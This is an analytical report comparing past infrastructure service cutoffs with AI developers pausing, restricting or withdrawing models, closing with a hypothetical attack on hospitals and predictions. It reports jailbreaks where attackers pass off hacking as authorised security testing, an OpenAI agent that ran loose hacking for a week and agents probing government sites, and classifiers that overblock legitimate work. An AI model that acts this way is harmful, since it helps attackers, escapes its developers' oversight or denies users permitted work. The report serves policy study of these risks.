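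This resembles the coordinated disclosure that O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, in which whoever finds a flaw gives those who can fix it time to prepare before attackers learn the details. The episode is good evidence that two competing developers can handle a dangerous discovery carefully and give a consistent public account of it. But Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they informed the government.

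A developer can hold back a finding much more easily than it can withdraw a product. Keeping these findings secret disrupted no customers, and neither did Anthropic's decision in April not to release Claude Mythos. Publishing might have brought prestige, but neither company gave up existing revenue by waiting, and each company's main competitor was waiting too. A company can also publish a finding later, whereas customers who leave during a shutdown may not return.

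Secrecy has drawbacks, however. Operators who don't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which systems to replace first, and someone else may make the same discovery in the meantime. The two companies urged everyone to move to the newer standards quickly, partly because they recognised that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

The two companies added safeguards to models already in use to stop them from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This was one of the milder measures in the 2023 proposal. Neither company announced that it was withdrawing a model because of the discoveries, and their statement does not commit them to withdrawing one if the safeguards fail.

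## What the cases have in common and what they predict

The table compares fifteen service cutoffs. "None known" means that no public account mentions any.

| Customer and supplier | Trigger | Who decided | Time from trigger to cutoff | Notice | Legal basis | Who else lost service | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks' website, Amazon, 2010 | Leaked cables and a call from a senator's staff | Amazon; person unknown | A day after the call | None known | Contract | None known | None |
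| WikiLeaks' donations, Valitor, 2011 | First donations through a new gateway | Valitor | Almost none | None | Contract, wrongly according to Iceland's courts | DataCell, which collected the money | Court order after 21 months |
| Parler, Amazon, 2021 | Capitol riot | Trust and safety team, by Amazon's account | Under five days | About a day | Contract | Parler's peaceful users | None |
| Daily Stormer, Cloudflare, 2017 | Coverage of a killing, and a claim that Cloudflare agreed with the site | Chief executive | About four days after the killing | None known | Contract | None known | None |
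| 8chan, Cloudflare, 2019 | Mass shooting | Cloudflare | About two days | Hours | Contract; the stated reason was lawlessness | The board's peaceful users | None |
| Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare, 2022 | Threats during a public campaign | Cloudflare | 12 days after the campaign began | None known | None cited; danger to life | The forum's peaceful users | None |
| Russia, Visa and Mastercard, 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | The companies | Nine days to the announcement | Several days | None; company values | Russians abroad, including opponents of the war | None |
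| Russian networks, Cogent, 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | Cogent | Eight days | About a day | Sanctions cited but not requiring it | Internet users in Central Asia | None known |
| Karim Khan, Microsoft, 2025 | US sanctions | Disputed between Microsoft and the court | 14 weeks at most | Talks with the court | Sanctions | None known | None |
| Nayara, Microsoft, 2025 | EU sanctions | Microsoft | Ten days at most | None | Apparently Microsoft's reading of EU law | None known | Within days, after a lawsuit |
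| Unit 8200, Microsoft, 2025 | Newspaper report | Microsoft, after an outside review | 50 days | A public review | Contract | None known | None known |
| Ukrainian troops, Starlink, 2022 (reported) | Ukrainian advance | Elon Musk | Unknown | None known | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Developers in China, OpenAI, 2024 | None made public | OpenAI | Unknown | Two weeks | Contract | Some users in permitted countries received warnings | None |
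| Windsurf, Anthropic, 2025 | Reports that OpenAI was buying it | Anthropic | Weeks | Under a week | None cited; commercial choice | Windsurf's free users | After about six weeks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 users, Anthropic, 2026 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | US government | About a day | A 90-minute ultimatum, then an immediate order | Export controls, on an untested theory | Americans, whom the order did not cover | After 18 days |

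### Who decides, and what they find out first

Most of these cutoffs followed an external event, such as a riot, a war, a sanction or a newspaper report. In the cases outside AI, no supplier cut off service because its own measurements had crossed a threshold it had set in advance.

OpenAI came closer to this in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI halted some internal work with Astra. On 18 August it also reported a two-week pause in training, but that pause seems to have begun before the conclusion about Astra, which was only 11 days old.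 The pause was probably a response to the hack of Hugging Face in July. Neither the halt nor the pause took a product away from customers.

Some of the fastest decisions were each made by a single person. Matthew Prince dropped the Daily Stormer in a morning, while Microsoft, with its lawyers and consultants, took seven weeks to decide about Unit 8200. Visa and Mastercard fit this pattern least well, because both answer to shareholders, banks and governments, yet they decided to leave Russia nine days after the invasion.

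Suppliers in a hurry seldom investigated much before cutting off service. Microsoft seems to have found out only after cutting off Nayara that it could keep serving the company. Anthropic banned accounts while it was still investigating the hacking campaign of September 2025. That is probably the best approach in an emergency, but it works only if the harm is done through accounts that the developer can identify.

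### The reasons suppliers give

Suppliers often cite their contracts, because the terms usually include a clause that fits. The contract shows that the supplier could act, but seldom why it acted when it did. Amazon's terms, for example, forbade violent content the whole time it hosted Parler. Iceland's courts ruled against Valitor, so a contract doesn't always protect the supplier.

A supplier can better defend a cutoff made under a sanction or government order, but it also has a reason to cut off more than the sanction or order requires. Douhan attributes overcompliance with sanctions partly to heavy penalties, which Anthropic was also threatened with in June 2026. Khan's case fits this pattern least well, because he lost one account while Microsoft kept serving the court that employed him.

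Cloudflare cited danger to life when it blocked Kiwi Farms, and US officials cited national security in June. These are the strongest reasons for acting within hours, but they are the hardest to check. Prince quoted none of the threats he had seen, and Anthropic said the officials gave it no details. Parler's users, by contrast, could read the posts that Amazon objected to. When a supplier cites its values, as Visa did, people can understand the decision without secret evidence, but customers can't predict what else those values might rule out.

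Scholars who study infrastructure companies' power over speech worry mainly that these companies make decisions out of public view and give customers little chance to object. Evelyn Douek made this criticism of web hosts after Parler went offline. The criticism applies better to the hidden limits that Anthropic first built into Fable 5 than to a complete model shutdown, which everyone notices.

### Common failures and their exceptions

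Cutoffs often take service from bystanders while the intended target keeps it or finds a replacement. Cogent's withdrawal reduced capacity in Kazakhstan, yet Russia's state-controlled carrier was still using Cogent days after the deadline. The Starlink whitelist in Ukraine was much more precise. WikiLeaks could replace its web host in a day but not its card payments, so how easily a target can find a replacement depends heavily on which service it loses.

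Cloudflare was the least consistent supplier. It published a rule against dropping sites like Kiwi Farms and broke it three days later. ICANN is the clearest exception, since it kept to its written policy on national domains even when Ukraine, under invasion, publicly asked it to revoke Russia's.

Several suppliers also waited for publicity before acting. Microsoft, for example, began its second review of its work for the Israeli military only after the Guardian's report. Publicity explains little about the Khan and Nayara cutoffs, which followed sanctions and became public afterwards.

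A cutoff can make customers distrust a supplier for years. Russia built its own card system after losing service in 2014, and the International Criminal Court replaced Microsoft's software. Ukraine, by contrast, still relies on Starlink because it has found nothing comparable. Most of an AI developer's customers can switch to a rival model much more easily than Ukraine can replace Starlink, so the developer has a stronger reason to avoid a shutdown.

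### What research on product recalls adds

In most of these cases, a supplier cut off another party. A developer that withdraws its own model is more like a manufacturer recalling a product.

Research described in strategy+business found that companies take longer over preventive recalls than over recalls that follow reports of damage or injury. Investors often treat a preventive recall as an admission of guilt, and the researchers suggested that companies might be delaying to protect their market value. This closely matches how suppliers respond to publicity. It also suggests that a developer would find it harder to withdraw a model over a jailbreak that nobody had yet exploited than over one that someone had already used to shut down a hospital.

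Managers may also delay acting until they know what caused the problem. Today's Medical Developments (2018) describes a study in which some working managers at medical device companies hesitated to recall a product until they clearly understood the root cause of the defect, because knowing it can reduce the cost of the recall. An AI developer that did the same could wait a long time, because it can't trace a model's behaviour to a bad batch of parts. It may be able to block a jailbreak without ever fully understanding it.

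*Before It's Too Late*, a mathematical model of recall timing, predicts that only some companies will consider delaying a recall, namely those that suffer more from outside reports of a defect and earn a high margin relative to the cost of a recall. These companies also put less effort into investigating defects, presumably because they gain less from finding them. A company that hears about a defect earlier won't necessarily recall the product earlier, because that depends on what it learns about the defect and on the penalty for delay. If the same is true of AI developers, laws that only set deadlines for reporting an incident may do little to speed up a withdrawal.

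Outside pressure could make managers more or less willing to act. In a review of recall research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that managers may respond to activists by recalling more products voluntarily, or may become rigid and hold back recalls to avoid looking incompetent. The reviewers call for more research on this, so a louder campaign may not make an AI developer act sooner.

Pausing a model as a precaution should cost less than recalling a car, because a developer can switch the model off in minutes and restore it just as easily, with nothing to collect or repair. But the developer may learn of the harm later than a carmaker would. People injured by a faulty car are often its owners, who complain to the manufacturer, while hackers won't complain that a model helped them, and the hospital they attack may not know which model they used.

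### Older patterns checked against the AI cases

The cases outside AI suggest that companies act once a problem becomes public. This is partly true of AI developers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and that OpenAI revealed on the 21st that its models were responsible. But at least part of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing about the problem. Its agent had been loose for a week before the company noticed, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026).

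In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). This sequence fits the pattern, although OpenAI made both announcements itself and may have planned them together.

Publicity is a useful predictor of broad, visible restrictions, but a poor one of account bans and government orders. Developers routinely ban hackers' accounts before the public hears of them, and OpenAI disclosed its finding about Astra within a day. Fable 5 went offline because of private calls between Amazon, officials and Anthropic.

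The older cases also suggest that companies follow one another in cutting off service, as Parler's suppliers did and as Lumen seems to have done in Russia. AI developers have done this much less with their own products. OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August, four days after Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. No competitor is known to have withdrawn a comparable model when Fable 5 went offline.

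Launches and disclosures give more support to the idea. On 28 September OpenAI delayed a new version of Astra, and two days later Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But AI executives met President Trump in between, so both companies may have been responding to the same political pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents within a few weeks of each other that summer, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the Office of Rep. Lieu's website.

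AI developers might be less likely to copy one another's cutoffs than the companies that dropped Parler were. Amazon had little to gain by keeping Parler after Apple and Google had dropped it, but when one AI developer withdraws its best model, its rivals can win its customers by keeping their own models on sale. They will probably follow only if the danger clearly affects their models too.

The pattern most likely to carry over to an emergency is that developers' measures affect people they weren't meant for. The June order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic's cutoff applied to everyone. OpenAI's warnings about China reached people who said they worked elsewhere, and the classifier that Anthropic trained after the June shutdown blocks more harmless coding requests. The main exception is bans on accounts that had been investigated. The problem is worst when a developer has to sort people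 by something it doesn't record, such as nationality, or has no time to investigate.

Companies also tend to obey legal orders, much as the older cases would suggest. Anthropic refused officials' requests on 12 June but complied within five hours of the letter, even though it disputed the evidence. Microsoft was slower to obey the sanctions on Khan, but it is hard to find a case where a large supplier openly defied a binding order and kept the service running.

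### Why AI developers may be slower

Withdrawing a leading model would cost a developer far more than dropping Parler cost Amazon. Anthropic objected in June to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Visa and Mastercard gave up a meaningful share of their revenue when they left Russia, but they could keep selling their main product elsewhere.

The July hack shows how customers can affect the decision to switch off a model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved, which it had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). It did not announce a withdrawal of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that was also involved. OpenAI had a good reason to treat them differently, since the models in the test ran without the safeguards that protect customers' versions. But the prototype was also much easier to switch off because it had no paying customers.

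A shutdown can hurt the people it is meant to protect. A developer that withdrew a model because criminals were using it to attack hospitals might also deprive those hospitals of a tool they use to defend themselves. Cloudflare faced a simpler choice with Kiwi Farms, because nobody was relying on the forum for protection.

The developer may not be able to shut off every copy of its model. If attackers can get similar help from published or stolen weights, a shutdown does little to stop them and hurts lawful customers.

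Finally, much of the evidence may be technical and secret. Journalists could read Parler's posts and judge Amazon's decision for themselves, but in June almost nobody outside the companies and the government had read Amazon's report. Secrecy can be necessary, since publishing a jailbreak helps attackers, but it also makes it easier for a developer to dismiss a real danger or for officials to exaggerate one.

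### Why they may act sooner

These comparisons may well make AI developers look slower to act than they would be, because the companies depend on their staff, many of whom worry about dangerous AI. OpenAI delayed the new version of Astra in September because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that more of the company's researchers would leave if it didn't pause.

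Developers have also prepared more than Amazon or Cloudflare had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of models in training and testing, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts several teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The medical device managers, by contrast, waited to understand a defect before acting.

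State and European laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer that has to tell the authorities about a danger within days will find it harder to explain why it left the model running.

This argument is convincing for models that are still in training or about to launch, but weaker for models that customers already use. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers its own training and testing, and both of its pauses affected research. OpenAI says it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, about three weeks after its finding about Astra, once it had introduced new safety requirements.

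Monitoring also has to detect the problem. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), reported that outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents and that several had gone unnoticed for months. In the same report, people familiar with OpenAI's investigation said company lawyers had shaped it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged a deeper inquiry.

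Safety-minded staff may also disagree with those who want a shutdown. In June, Anthropic's specialists thought the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the company's later tests supported that view. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Expertise can therefore make a developer slower to withdraw a model, sometimes for good reasons. Safety staff and planning should make quick, partial restrictions more likely, but there is little evidence yet that they would lead a developer to withdraw its main product.

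### An invented emergency: attacks on hospitals

In a hypothetical emergency, a frontier developer sells its leading model directly and through one cloud reseller. Hospitals, banks and software companies depend on it, and an older model is still in service. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, a security firm privately tells the developer that criminals are using the leading model to break into hospitals and lock their records. Three hospitals have lost access to patient files. The criminals get past the model's safeguards by claiming that the hospitals hired them to test security.

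The security firm CrowdStrike found that four hacking groups had used Claude and DeepSeek's open-weight models in attacks between May and August 2026, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care. The groups often persuaded the models that the attacks were authorised security tests. The public learned of the groups' use of the models in October.

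The percentages below are judgements from a small and unrepresentative set of cases, and one more real emergency could change them a good deal.

By Tuesday evening the developer has linked 30 accounts to the attacks. It will probably (90%) ban them within hours and keep selling the model to everyone else, because developers ban accounts often and lose little by doing so. This prediction would look wrong if the developer withdrew the whole model in response to the first report, or if it left the accounts open until Wednesday.

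On Wednesday morning the attackers return through new accounts, some of them at the reseller, where the developer can't see the traffic. The developer will probably tighten its safety classifiers before it suspends any large group of customers (85%). The new settings will probably block legitimate security work, including some by hospital staff trying to repair their systems (90%). A mass suspension with no earlier change to the classifiers would count against the first prediction. The second would fail if refusals of legitimate security requests did not rise after the change.

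If a newspaper names the model at 11 a.m. on Wednesday and reports that a fourth hospital is turning ambulances away, the developer will probably announce a broader restriction within a day, such as an identity check for anyone who wants help with hacking tools (75%). The prediction fails if the developer announces nothing by Thursday morning. If the developer knows about the ambulances and announces the restriction before the article appears, that would be evidence that developers respond to harm even without publicity. Harm and publicity often occur together, as they did with Kiwi Farms, so outsiders would need the company's internal records to tell which mattered more.

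If officials call at 5 p.m. and ask the developer to take the model offline for everyone, but issue no order, the developer will probably keep it running for at least some customers unless an order arrives (75%). Anthropic did so in June, and this developer can point to hospitals that rely on the model. But the estimate can't be much higher, because patients are already in danger and the older model could take over some of the work. The June order may also have made developers more cautious. One person told Axios at the time that companies would no longer defy the White House. A complete voluntary withdrawal would count against this prediction and be the best evidence so far that AI developers act sooner than other suppliers.

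Suppose a developer receives an order at 9 a.m. on a Thursday that takes effect immediately and bars every user whose identity nobody has verified. The developer will almost certainly comply within 12 hours (95%). It will probably also cut off some verified users (80%), because a reseller holds many of the identity records. If the order named particular accounts instead, the chance of the developer cutting off users the order didn't cover would be closer to 20%. The first prediction would be wrong if the developer kept the service running while it challenged the order in court, and the second would be wrong if it kept every verified customer connected.

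Three competitors are still selling models of similar ability. None will withdraw its leading model by 9 a.m. on Friday, 72 hours after the first report (90%), though at least one will probably announce stricter safeguards (70%). If even one competitor withdrew its model without itself being ordered to, that would suggest that developers follow one another more than they have so far. If all three said nothing about their safeguards, they would be following one another even less than predicted.

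The criminals will probably still be attacking hospitals on Friday morning (80%). They can switch to a competitor's model or to open weights that nobody can withdraw, and the attacks CrowdStrike studied already used two kinds of model. If security firms saw the attacks stop soon after the cutoff and not resume by Friday, that would count against the prediction. Even a pause of a few hours could give hospitals time to disconnect vulnerable systems and restore patient records.

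On Friday the model is still offline for most people. When access returns, hospitals, security firms and other named organisations will probably get it back before the general public (80%), as some users of Mythos 5 did in June. This prediction would be wrong if the developer restored service to everyone at once, which would be easier if it had already repaired the safeguard or if the order turned out to be based on a mistake.
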